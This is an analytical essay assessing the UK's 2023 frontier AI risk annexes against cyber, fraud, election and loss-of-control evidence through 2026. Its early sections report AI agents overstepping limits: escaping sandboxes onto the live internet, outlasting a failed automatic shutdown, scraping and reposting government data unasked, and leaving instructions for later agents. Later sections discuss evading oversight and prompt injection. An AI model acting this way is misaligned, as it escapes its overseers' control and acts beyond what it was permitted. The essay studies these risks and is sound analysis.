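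Other incidents had different causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection but had connected them to the internet by mistake, so the models' actions were much easier to excuse in these cases. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people were lumping such cases together. In his view, the cases were alike in that nobody was monitoring the tests.

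#### OpenAI's September pause

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 is closer to what the paper meant by loss of control, because an agent got around a restriction. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during training. It found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported.

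OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Around the same time, it disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that, in one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. This did little harm, but nobody had asked the agents to do it.

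This was OpenAI's second pause in about three months. In July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during safety testing, and OpenAI had then improved its security. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the September escape showed those improvements were insufficient. OpenAI had already found in another model that persistence was part of the problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model trained for long tasks has more opportunities to do something unwanted, and that this one failed in ways that pre-release tests had missed.

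Together these cases make the paper's claim about disposition considerably more plausible than it was in 2023, because they show that agents sometimes override limits to finish a task without any malicious instruction. The most serious versions of the argument require agents to pursue influence beyond their task, and none of these cases shows that.

The frequency of such behaviour remains uncertain. After its four incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. But the search included many tasks in which an agent had no chance to reach anyone outside, so four in 481 million is not a valid failure rate.

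### Capability in 2025 and 2026

The paper's cautious assessment of AI capabilities held up for longer. When the House of Lords Library wrote its briefing for January 2026, experts still agreed that AI systems could not undermine human control. The briefing also cited AISI's finding from the previous month that models were getting better at some of the skills they would need to escape human control.

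Hacking has improved fastest of the three abilities on the 2023 list. OpenAI's models solved 27% of the problems in one kind of hacking test in August 2025 and 76% by November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. The following summer, OpenAI reported early evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", a cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety policy.

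Replication is harder to judge from the incidents. None of the main behaviours AISI described involved a model copying itself, and the agents did not try to break out of the institute's test environment. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Something the agent set up therefore outlasted its run, which is a small part of what a system would have to do to survive attempts to remove it.

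Under the paper's definition, active loss of control occurs only if an AI succeeds against countermeasures, so the quality of the countermeasures matters as much as the skill of the AI. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, and OpenAI was able to stop work on its best models altogether, so active loss of control as the paper defines it has not happened. But AISI wrote that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on an attentive person rather than a technical barrier.

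The response to these incidents also bears on the passive argument. Anthropic's first scan of its transcripts flagged 9.2 million, far more than its staff could read, so it had Claude review them. This was probably the only practical option, and it meant that people relied on an AI system to tell them what AI systems had done. Political pressure also worked much as the drafters had expected. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown, but President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

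## The intelligence-based assessment of risks to 2025

Annex B only assesses risks up to 2025, which makes it the easiest of the 2023 papers to check. The government's passages on loss of control gave almost no dates, so it is hard to say what would refute them. Annex B covers generative AI, meaning systems that create new text, images, audio or video. This includes the image generators that the main paper left out, and two of the main risks Annex B describes, deepfakes and child sexual abuse images, depend on them.

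### Sources and authorship

Annex B describes its sources in a single sentence, as existing and new research, intelligence assessments, "expert insights" and open sources. The UK government's PDF edition names no author or department. The annex has no notes, so readers cannot tell which judgements came from intelligence and which from open sources. The main paper's 279 notes have faults, but readers can use them to find out when a claim had only one source.

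Intelligence analysts very likely wrote Annex B. Its paragraphs are numbered, one judgement begins "We assess that", and most of the forecasts use a fixed vocabulary of probability. Within weeks, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British computer networks, wrote in its 2023 annual review that AI was "more likely to amplify existing cyber threats than create wholly new ones", according to Lewis Silkin's *NCSC 2023 annual review*, a law firm's summary. One of Annex B's central sentences is the same except that it has "risks" in place of "cyber threats", so the two texts probably had a common source inside government.

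The government continued to publish assessments of this kind. In May 2025 Cabinet Office minister Pat McFadden presented an NCSC paper on AI and hacking, saying "we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", as Tech Monitor reported.

### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts use a standard scale that ties phrases to ranges of percentages. Annex B prints it on its last page.

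| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

According to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, analysts express likelihood in words because a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgements that mostly don't rest on quantitative data. The scale ensures that writer and reader mean roughly the same thing by each word. It also forces analysts to commit to a likelihood instead of writing only that something "might" happen.

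The seven ranges leave out 30 of the 100 percentage points. An analyst who puts a chance at 37% has no phrase for it and must choose between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility". The gaps look deliberate. If the ranges touched, 35% and 36% would get different words, though no analyst could tell those chances apart. The gaps also allow for differences between readers, who attach quite different numbers to the same phrase without a key.

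Annex B states that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". On the yardstick, this means a 25% to 35% chance that AI would fully automate hacking within about two years, a surprisingly high figure to give other governments in 2023. A minister reading quickly might miss this and take "unlikely" as a no. Annex B also states that generative AI would "almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers, which means a chance of at least 95%.

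Many of the most important judgements cannot be placed on the probability yardstick. The analysts wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, which is the kind of wording the yardstick is meant to prevent. They also wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to create novel malware, without stating the comparison.

Annex B gives no confidence ratings either. Under the UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards*, which set out good practice for British intelligence analysts, each probability should come with one. A rating would help readers judge whether an estimate of 30%, for example, was based on dozens of failed attempts to automate hacking or was a guess made for lack of evidence.

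### Domains, actors and risks

Annex B sorts the risks into "at least three overlapping domains".

- **Digital risks** include cybercrime and hacking, along with fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images. The analysts expected these to be the most likely and the most harmful to 2025.
- **Risks to political systems and societies** include the manipulation and deception of whole populations. These would grow until they were as significant as the digital ones.
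- **Physical risks** would "likely" rise as organisations built generative AI into infrastructure and other physical systems.

Two months later, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) used almost the same division in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*. They worked at the Alan Turing Institute centre headed by Alexander Babuta, who had reviewed the main paper. They took the scheme from a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and others on malicious uses of AI. In that report, physical security covered people using AI to attack physical systems. The British analysts kept the label but used it for accidents too.

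The domains group risks by where the harm occurs, while the main paper groups them by whether anyone intended it. The analysts distinguished a "threat", which needs an actor with intent, from a "risk", which doesn't, but they didn't organise the document around this distinction. The two documents also use "misuse" differently. In the main paper it means deliberate harm. Annex B refers to "malicious use, misuse or mishap" as three separate things, and its heading "Insecure use and misuse" covers organisations that adopt AI carelessly. The government published both documents on the same day, apparently without reconciling them.

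#### Who might do harm

The analysts expected criminals to take up generative AI about as fast as everyone else, with a few innovative groups ahead of the rest. Criminals would "highly likely" use it to make scams, ransomware, data theft, voice cloning and abuse images more frequent and sophisticated. Terrorists might use it for propaganda, recruitment, fundraising and planning attacks. Political activists and people acting alone would "likely" use it too.

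The list omits hostile states. The analysts said they had excluded military uses, but that exclusion doesn't necessarily cover a state that steals documents or spreads false stories, and Annex B doesn't mention such activity. The reason was probably diplomatic, since the government wrote these papers for a summit that China would attend, and its September scope document had already confined misuse to "non-state actors". Officials can hardly have overlooked hostile states, because three months later, in January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* put the most capable states first among those who could benefit from AI.

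#### Six significant risks

Annex B lists six risks that could appear by 2025. (The web edition prints the first one twice.)

1. Cyber-attacks become faster, larger and more effective, through tailored phishing and replicating malware.
2. AI systems bring new weaknesses of their own. An attacker might corrupt the training data, or hide instructions in a document that the AI will read, a trick called prompt injection.
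3. Trust in information wears away as deepfakes and realistic bots spread.
4. Political persuasion becomes cheaper, more frequent and more closely targeted.
5. Organisations adopt AI carelessly, leading to leaked data, biased decisions and dependence on a few suppliers.
6. AI gathers instructions for weapons, including chemical, biological and radiological ones.

Annex B does not list loss of control among its risks. Its closest remarks are that some unforeseen risks would result from the "lack of predictability of AI systems" and that experts disagreed on whether generative AI was a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence. The short horizon explains much of this omission, since the main paper said that the systems of 2023 posed no significant risk of loss of control. Habit may explain the rest, since intelligence agencies mostly study people who mean harm, and a program that misbehaves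 by itself has no obvious place in that work.

### What the main paper borrowed

The main paper took two of its judgements on cyber-attacks from Annex B, one on lower barriers for less skilled attackers and the other on faster, larger intrusion.

The main paper loses some of the assessment's meaning. Its readers have no reason to think that "almost certainly" stands for a number, because the key is in the assessment. The analysts also expected a sharp increase in the speed and scale of "some threats", but the main paper says that future AI would increase the speed and scale of attacks in general.

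CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* reported that AI was "likely" to help create faster and larger attacks by 2025. The analysts had written only that AI "can be used" in this way. On the yardstick, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75%, a forecast the analysts had not made.

### The unclear deadline

Checking the forecasts requires choosing an end date, because the paper's wording varies. The title uses "to 2025", many of the judgements use "by 2025", and one paragraph refers to "the next 18 months", which ends in late April 2025 if counted from publication. "By 2025" could mean the first day of that year or the last.

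Somebody was still working on the document in mid-July 2023 or later, because a chart in Annex B comparing how quickly apps reached 100 million users includes Threads, which Meta launched on 5 July and which took five days. If the 18-month sentence dates from around then, its period ends in January 2025, so the phrases are consistent and the analysts were looking as far as the start of 2025.

The table still uses the end of 2025. The longer period is a harder test of reassuring forecasts because it leaves more time for events to prove them wrong. Each percentage is the probability that Annex B gave to the statement as worded here.

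| Judgement | Chance given | Result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models do not overtake the best commercial ones | 80–90% | Right |
| AI does not fully automate hacking | 65–75% | Right |
| Criminals create little novel malware with AI | None | Mostly right |
| AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones | None | Right |
| Digital risks are the most likely and most harmful | None | Right |
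| Political risks become as significant as digital ones | None | No good evidence |
| Supply chains still hinder sophisticated physical attacks | 95–100% | Right |
| Synthetic media could be a large share of online content by 2026 | None | Right for new text, otherwise unclear |

### Cyber forecasts

#### Open models

The analysts thought it "highly unlikely" that open models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025. They were right, however the deadline is read. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the lead in January 2025 with R1, an open model that roughly matched one OpenAI had released a few months earlier. The AI Security Institute's comparisons of open and closed models on hacking tasks also support this conclusion.

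This was less reassuring for defenders than the wording suggests, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that in November 2026 the NCSC partly attributed a rise in AI-assisted attacks to the availability of "cheap, capable open models". Annex B also warned that open models spread access to AI and that some lacked effective safeguards.

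#### Automated hacking

In January 2024 the NCSC gave a fuller version of the forecast on hacking. It estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers over two years: the most capable states; less capable states, the firms that sell to them, and organised criminals; and novices. It expected the largest gain in novices' ability to trick people, through phishing for example, which started from a low level. It expected a "minimal" gain for organised criminals writing malware and none for novices moving between machines inside a network. These estimates assumed no major breakthrough in AI.

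Sixteen months later, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* repeated the central judgement and extended it by two years, although models had improved a lot in between. It again called advanced attacks automated from start to finish "unlikely", and said skilled people would have to stay involved.

The best evidence about real attacks came from the AI company Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made a handful of decisions in each campaign, and the model sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. Annex B had led its readers to expect this mostly but not fully automated hacking, although it had not included a state among its threat actors.

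A correct forecast is weak evidence of good judgement here. An event with a 30% chance fails to happen seven times in ten, so the forecast would have looked just as sound if the true chance had been 5% or 50%. Changes in the evidence after 2025 suggest that the analysts were right not to set the chance lower.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then built harder practice networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows networks for office work, administration and research, and its designers did not plant a route through it. The models started with a connection but no login, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research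 network's chief administrator without human help.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed. The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while the older one took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A third, earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

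The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security staff were watching, and the testers had disabled one of Windows' password protections. A badly configured router also let the models reach the inner network without first breaking into the outer machines. These are serious caveats, and a company with an alert security team would have been a harder target. But almost any criminal could afford $168, and moving between machines on a network was among the tasks the NCSC had expected AI to help with least.

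This evidence casts doubt on the NCSC's 2025 forecast, which had a few weeks left to run if "to 2027" means the start of that year. It does not refute Annex B, whose period had ended at least eleven months earlier. The NCSC published a response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the day the results came out.

The judgement about using AI to find software flaws became outdated fastest. The analysts described experiments in this area as "significantly less mature" than AI's help with phishing. By May 2025, the NCSC expected this work to produce the most significant development in AI hacking. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that by November 2026 major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux had patched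 more than a thousand in a month.

#### Novel malware

The forecast that criminals would be "less likely" to create novel malware probably means less likely than to commit the frauds and thefts mentioned in the previous sentence, and on that reading it was right. Whether the two best-known cases of 2025 fit the forecast also depends on what counts as "novel". In August 2025 Anthropic reported that somebody in Britain with little apparent skill had used its chatbot to write ransomware, which they sold for between $400 and $1,200. The program was new but used familiar methods. In November Google described malware that queries a language model while it runs, to generate commands or rewrite parts of itself. That technique is new, though Google linked the most developed example to Russian military intelligence and found that others were still experimental.

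The ransomware seller is better evidence for the other cyber forecast, that AI would let less sophisticated people carry out attacks they couldn't have managed before. According to Anthropic, the seller couldn't have written the key parts of the ransomware without AI.

#### Old methods, faster

The central claim of Annex B, that AI would amplify existing risks more than create new ones, has held up well past 2025. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, most successful attacks on British organisations in the year to August 2026 relied on known software flaws, stolen passwords or deceiving staff. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways. In November 2026 the NCSC reported that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with AI agents was new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker only what they could already get. The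 agents added speed and persistence, as Martin described. They search exhaustively and cost little to run in large numbers.

The analysts also expected the speed and scale of some threats to increase "sharply", but evidence of this came late. The NCSC (2024) said in its annual review that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. But Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that as late as September 2026, software companies were issuing fixes at record rates and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" that had begun in September.

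Incident counts don't show how much AI has contributed to cyber attacks. The NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, Constantin reported. It had counted 204 the year before and 89 the year before that, so there has been no steady rise to attribute to AI. The counts also depend on which attacks succeed and which victims come forward, and the NCSC may have changed how it counts. There is no public evidence that AI played an important part in the most damaging British attack of 2025, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the company about £196 million directly and slowed the national economy.

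Officials have also moved their dates forward. In June 2026 the NCSC assessed that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Within five months, organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks by AI agents. The NCSC's newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), again makes projections to 2028.

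#### Defence

Annex B said that generative AI would also improve digital defences, but not whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, argued in September 2026 that attackers would benefit more in the short term, because nobody can yet trust automated defences enough to let them act freely. But the NCSC's annual review, published that November, said the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their networks and can change them.

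Both can be true, since an advantage is of little use to an organisation that hasn't installed last year's updates. The government has begun to use AI on its own systems. Martin reported that a pilot called Project DROMOS, planned for four weeks, found hundreds of possible security problems in them, some of them critical. In 2025 the NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everybody would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, and therefore expected that a divide would "almost certainly" open between systems that kept up and the many that did not.

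The second item on Annex B's list, attacks on AI systems themselves, also came true. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that prompt injection and similar techniques could already let an attacker use an AI system to get into the wider network it was connected to. Few people outside the field worried about this in 2023.

### Fraud and abuse images

The analysts ranked digital risks first partly because of fraud and child sexual abuse images, and the evidence for both grew quickly.

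Professional Security's *AI safety report* quotes an account of criminals who posed as bank officials on a video call, using live deepfakes, and stole $25 million. This is evidently the case of the engineering firm Arup, where an employee in Hong Kong paid out the money in early 2024 after a call with what looked like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Annex B had named impersonation among the risks most likely to appear. But one case doesn't show how much fraud depends on AI, and fraud statistics seldom record whether the criminal used it.

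Abuse images are easier to count, because the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, examines each one. In October 2023, the month Annex B came out, the charity reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. It judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. As the technology improved, the number of AI-generated abuse videos the charity found rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

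These counts depend on where the charity looks and don't measure how much material exists. But a rise of that size is hard to explain by searching alone, and it's the clearest case of a threat growing as sharply as the analysts had predicted. Janjeva and colleagues warned in 2023 that police who can't tell real images from generated ones may spend their time searching for children who don't exist while real children wait for help.

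### Elections and synthetic media

The assessment forecast that political risks would catch up with digital ones by 2025. There was good reason to take this seriously. Disinformation was the risk mentioned most often in the roughly 50 interviews that Janjeva and colleagues carried out. Fake recordings of politicians had circulated just before Slovakia's election in September 2023, too late for fact-checkers to respond properly. Another, of the Labour leader Keir Starmer, appeared on the first day of his party's conference that October. Britain, the United States, India and the European Union were all due to vote in 2024.

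The elections went better than many had feared. Researchers at the same Alan Turing Institute centre found 16 viral AI-generated falsehoods during the British general election campaign and 11 across the European and French elections. They found no evidence that any had changed a result, but they did report other damage, such as voters doubting genuine material and fake pornography targeting female politicians.

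Annex B predicted that political risks would be on a par with digital risks, and this is the one forecast in the table that looks wrong. By 2025, digital risks had produced thousands of abuse videos and a $25 million theft from one company, and nothing comparable had come to light in politics. It is difficult to prove that a falsehood changed nobody's vote, though, and counts of viral posts miss private messages and slow changes in belief. The forecast was also among the hardest to define, since the analysts never said how to compare harm to an election with the theft of a database.

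The assessment's predictions may simply have been early. More people now ask chatbots about politics, and newer models are more persuasive. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, which covers the February 2026 edition of the review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, lists deepfakes among growing concerns.

The forecast about synthetic media was vaguer still. Annex B gives no source for it, but in 2022 the European police agency Europol had repeated an estimate that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. The annex's phrase, "a large proportion", was sensibly more cautious. The prediction came true early for new written articles. The marketing firm Graphite ran a detection program over 65,000 English-language web pages and estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of the newest ones. Detection programs make mistakes, and nobody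 has a similar estimate for everything online. Graphite also found that AI-written articles rarely appeared in Google's results, so synthetic content may be a much smaller share of what people see than of what is published.

### Physical attacks

The analysts thought it "almost certain" that dependence on physical supply chains would remain an impediment to using generative AI for sophisticated attacks. This was right, and it was almost bound to be, because any obstacle counts as an impediment and chatbots can't supply chemicals. The laboratory trial in which novices with AI did little better than novices without it also supports the forecast, although some of those failures began with bad advice from the models.

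People have used AI to help plan simpler attacks. After a bombing at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, the FBI said that the dead suspect had consulted an AI chat program about explosives. Prosecutors charged another man with supplying him with ammonium nitrate. The supply chain didn't prevent the attack, but investigators were able to arrest the alleged supplier.

Annex B also warned that the other barriers to weapons, such as obtaining components and practical know-how, "have been falling", and that AI could speed this up. That warning has not yet been tested by events. Janjeva and colleagues put more weight on the remaining barriers. They saw a significant technical leap between questioning a chatbot and producing a lethal substance, which they thought limited the chatbot's value to unskilled people.

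It is unclear whether the remaining physical forecast, that risks would "likely" rise as AI entered infrastructure, has come true. The NCSC agreed in 2025 that AI in critical infrastructure "almost certainly" gave attackers more to aim at, but there is still no well-documented attack on a power station or water company through its AI. Ordinary hacking already endangers such systems. Constantin reported that Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. The NCSC now considers it "highly likely" (an 80% to 90% chance on the yardstick) that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028.

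## The Government Office for Science paper on future risks

Annex A looked as far ahead as 2030, whereas Annex B looked about two years ahead. GO-Science had much less evidence to use in writing Annex A, because most of its questions were about systems that nobody had built. An intelligence analyst can extrapolate from past crimes, but GO-Science relied heavily on asking people what they expected.

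### Whom GO-Science asked

GO-Science combined desk research with advice from more than 50 experts, who often had "unreasonable deadlines". The acknowledgements in the UK government's edition of Annex A list 50 people. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg, while OpenAI and Anthropic had one each. The academics included Geoffrey Hinton, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor. Officials from most of the large departments, GCHQ, the National Crime Agency and the Food Standards Agency also contributed.

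This group was much broader than the eight reviewers of the main paper, but readers can't tell who held which view. GO-Science attributed views to "many experts" or "some experts" without giving numbers, so "many" could mean a dozen people or forty.

### When human-level AI might arrive

GO-Science used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a machine that performs at human level or better across most cognitive tasks. The experts' estimates for its arrival ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, though GO-Science warned that the experts were not a representative sample. Published surveys from 2011 to 2022 had estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates between 2040 and 2068. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years.

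The experts disagreed about both what would count as AGI and how to reach it. Some expected that more computing power, data and money would keep producing new abilities from existing designs. Others thought this approach would reach its limits and further progress would need new designs and better hardware. GO-Science listed four things that could make the companies' approach falter: a shortage of computing power, a plateau in the scaling laws, a lack of good training data, or weak demand. None of these had stopped progress by June 2026, when GO-Science updated its work. In the update, it wrote that AGI might come well after 2030 if current designs turned out to have fundamental limits, or before 2030 if they did not.

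GO-Science also told readers to consider who was forecasting that AGI was imminent. Many of these people had a commercial interest in saying so, since a reputation for powerful technology attracts investors and users. GO-Science judged that these incentives were "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. The phrase means an 80% to 90% chance on the probability yardstick printed in both Annex A and Annex B. The government published this judgement a week before it hosted the same companies at the summit.

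The warning that AI companies have a motive to exaggerate was fair, but that motive doesn't make their forecasts wrong. GO-Science acknowledged that company staff might know more about their next models than anyone outside, and that independent experts generally couldn't inspect them. The people with the best information also had the strongest reason to exaggerate, and outsiders had no good way to correct for this. So far, people who expected existing methods to keep working have made better forecasts than those who expected them to stall.

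GO-Science dealt with the disagreement by setting AGI aside and focusing the annex on particular capabilities and how people use them. A system can be dangerous without being AGI, for example if it writes excellent malware but can't plan a holiday.

### Eight categories of risk

GO-Science expected future risks to fall into eight categories. It sorted them by how the harm comes about, whereas the main paper's categories depend mostly on whether anyone intended the harm, so the two schemes only partly match.

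| Category in Annex A | Nearest heading in the main paper | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious actor gains new capabilities | Misuse | Good |
| Someone without malice misapplies a system | Societal harms | Loose, since one person's mistake may hurt only a few people |
| A model performs its intended task badly | Societal harms | Good for bias, but the main paper put misdiagnosis under loss of control |
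| AI systems interact with unintended results | None | Poor |
| AI affects social, political and economic systems | Societal harms | Good |
| People lose control and the system then acts harmfully | Loss of control | Good |
| People rely on AI too much to undo it | Loss of control | Good |
| Public concern reduces the benefits of AI | None | Poor |

Interactions between AI systems are hard to classify because every system involved may be working properly. Suppose two booksellers each let a program set the price of the same rare book. One program charges 20% more than its rival, and the other charges 5% less. Each round of repricing raises the price by 14%, so a £10 book costs about £137 after 20 rounds. Neither owner means harm, both programs follow their instructions, and either owner could stop the process. The price rise could be classed as a societal harm because nobody wanted it, but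 a developer couldn't work out the remedy from that heading. Testing either program alone would find nothing wrong, so someone has to test them together. AISI's 2026 hacking exercise produced a small example, in which later agents found and used instructions left by an earlier one.

Public concern is an odder item because the harm is the loss of benefits people might have had. It resembles the main paper's "overarching risk", a loss of trust, which also sits outside that paper's three headings. The loss is real only if the concern is unjustified. Patients who refuse a diagnostic tool that doesn't work, for example, are protected by refusing it. GO-Science did not separate justified from unjustified concern.

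GO-Science also argued that spending money on today's problems was "likely to be good preparation" for some future risks, since these would include worse versions of today's. It considered it "inefficient" to neglect clear, near-term risks in favour of unpredictable ones. This is convincing for fraud or hacking, where defences carry over from one year to the next, but less so for a system that hides what it is doing, because the products of 2023 gave defenders little practice against this.

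### The existential threat that GO-Science could not rule out

GO-Science defined an existential risk as one of "human extinction or societal collapse". Collapse is a much lower threshold than extinction, since societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out. GO-Science concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future frontier AI, wording that reappeared at the summit.

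The annex contains two versions of this conclusion. In the summary, the threat could come from AI that is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". In the body, GO-Science left out misuse. The summary version is harder to dispute because it also covers cases such as a terrorist group using an obedient AI system to design a virus.

GO-Science's definition of misalignment is also flawed. It counts a system as misaligned if it "has the capability" to pursue an objective in unintended ways. Taken literally, this includes a system that could do so but never does. The main paper rightly separates capability from disposition.

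#### Three pathways

GO-Science took three routes to catastrophe from other people's work, apparently two research papers and a post on the online forum LessWrong.

- **Misalignment.** A self-improving system that can act in the physical world without oversight pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and can stop them correcting it or switching it off.
- **Single point of failure.** One company wins such a technical lead that its model comes to run several essential systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
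- **Overreliance.** People hand over more and more control of critical systems until they depend on technology they don't fully understand, and can't contain its failures.

The second pathway has no close equivalent in the main paper, which treated market concentration as a risk factor and mostly described its effects on choice, privacy and democracy. GO-Science gave a more direct reason to worry about concentration. A hidden fault in one system affects only one hospital if ten hospitals each use a different system, but it affects all ten at once if they share that system. Competition initially creates this risk by producing a dominant supplier, and the resulting lack of competition increases it.

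According to the annex's summary, an existential threat would require AI to outpace people's defences, gain control of critical systems and "be able to avoid being switched off". The last condition fits only the first pathway, misalignment, and GO-Science attached it to that pathway alone in the body of the annex. In the overreliance case, people could still switch the AI off, but nobody would dare to because the hospitals or the power grid would stop too. The summary therefore makes the threat sound narrower than GO-Science's own analysis did.

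#### What "cannot rule out" establishes

GO-Science's conclusion that the threat could not be ruled out describes the state of the evidence and gives no probability. It would be true whether the chance of catastrophe was one in three or one in a million. Ruling the threat out would have required showing that no future system could ever meet the conditions, at a time when nobody could say what the next generation of models would do. No research available in 2023 could have supported the opposite conclusion, so readers learn little about AI from the one GO-Science reached.

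GO-Science's sentence counters the claim that the danger is impossible. It also supports cheap precautions, but the case for expensive ones depends on the probability, which it doesn't give. The sentence is compatible with a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies, which in a country of 67 million people amounts to 67,000 expected deaths, and with a one-in-a-million chance, which amounts to 67. The first might justify a large programme of regulation and the second perhaps a few research grants.

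GO-Science wrote in the annex's summary that many experts saw the threat of human extinction or the collapse of society as "highly unlikely". On the probability yardstick in the same document, that phrase means a chance of 10% to 20%, which would be an alarming estimate and is the closest the annex comes to giving a number. GO-Science was most likely using the phrase in its ordinary sense, though, because the body of the annex uses "very low likelihood" instead, which isn't on the yardstick. It cited no survey for either statement.

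In its June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science wrote that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". This is more direct than the double negative of 2023, but it still gives no probability. GO-Science excluded the likelihood of its new scenarios from the scope of that work.

#### Five capabilities to watch

The experts suggested five capabilities that would make an existential threat more likely:

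1. agency and autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out many steps towards a goal without supervision;
2. evading shutdown or oversight, including by copying itself elsewhere;
3. cooperating with other highly capable AI systems;
4. situational awareness, for instance if a system behaves differently in training and in use;
5. self-improvement.

GO-Science's list shares only self-replication with the main paper's list, which also includes manipulation and hacking. The main paper considers how a system might gain influence, while GO-Science's list is mostly about what would make a system hard to supervise. The 2026 incidents suggest that it was useful to consider supervision. The agents in those incidents needed hacking skill to do damage, but it was more surprising how long they kept working outside their instructions.

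The experts disagreed on whether these capabilities would appear only if developers designed them or might emerge unplanned. The difference matters for the law because it is much easier to forbid a company to build a self-copying system than to forbid a trait the company didn't intend and may not have noticed. Although Annex A states that it sets out no policy responses, GO-Science listed measures that might help, including compulsory reporting of large training runs and safety assessments that cover containment and shutdown.

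GO-Science noted that there was no agreed way to measure any of the five. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, a big advance on 2023, although its tests are not an agreed standard. On self-improvement, GO-Science reported in 2026 that leading developers already used AI to speed up important parts of their own research. It knew of at least one case in which AI had enabled a moderate breakthrough.

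### How GO-Science made five futures out of 32

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used scenarios because it doubted that anyone could forecast AI reliably. A scenario is a story about how the world might look, and officials can use it to check whether a policy would still work in that world. The full report, Annex C, describes how GO-Science arrived at its five scenarios.

GO-Science began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each, it defined two extreme outcomes for 2030, giving 32 possible worlds. It then compared every outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that seemed incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for the final five, and GO-Science scored each from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

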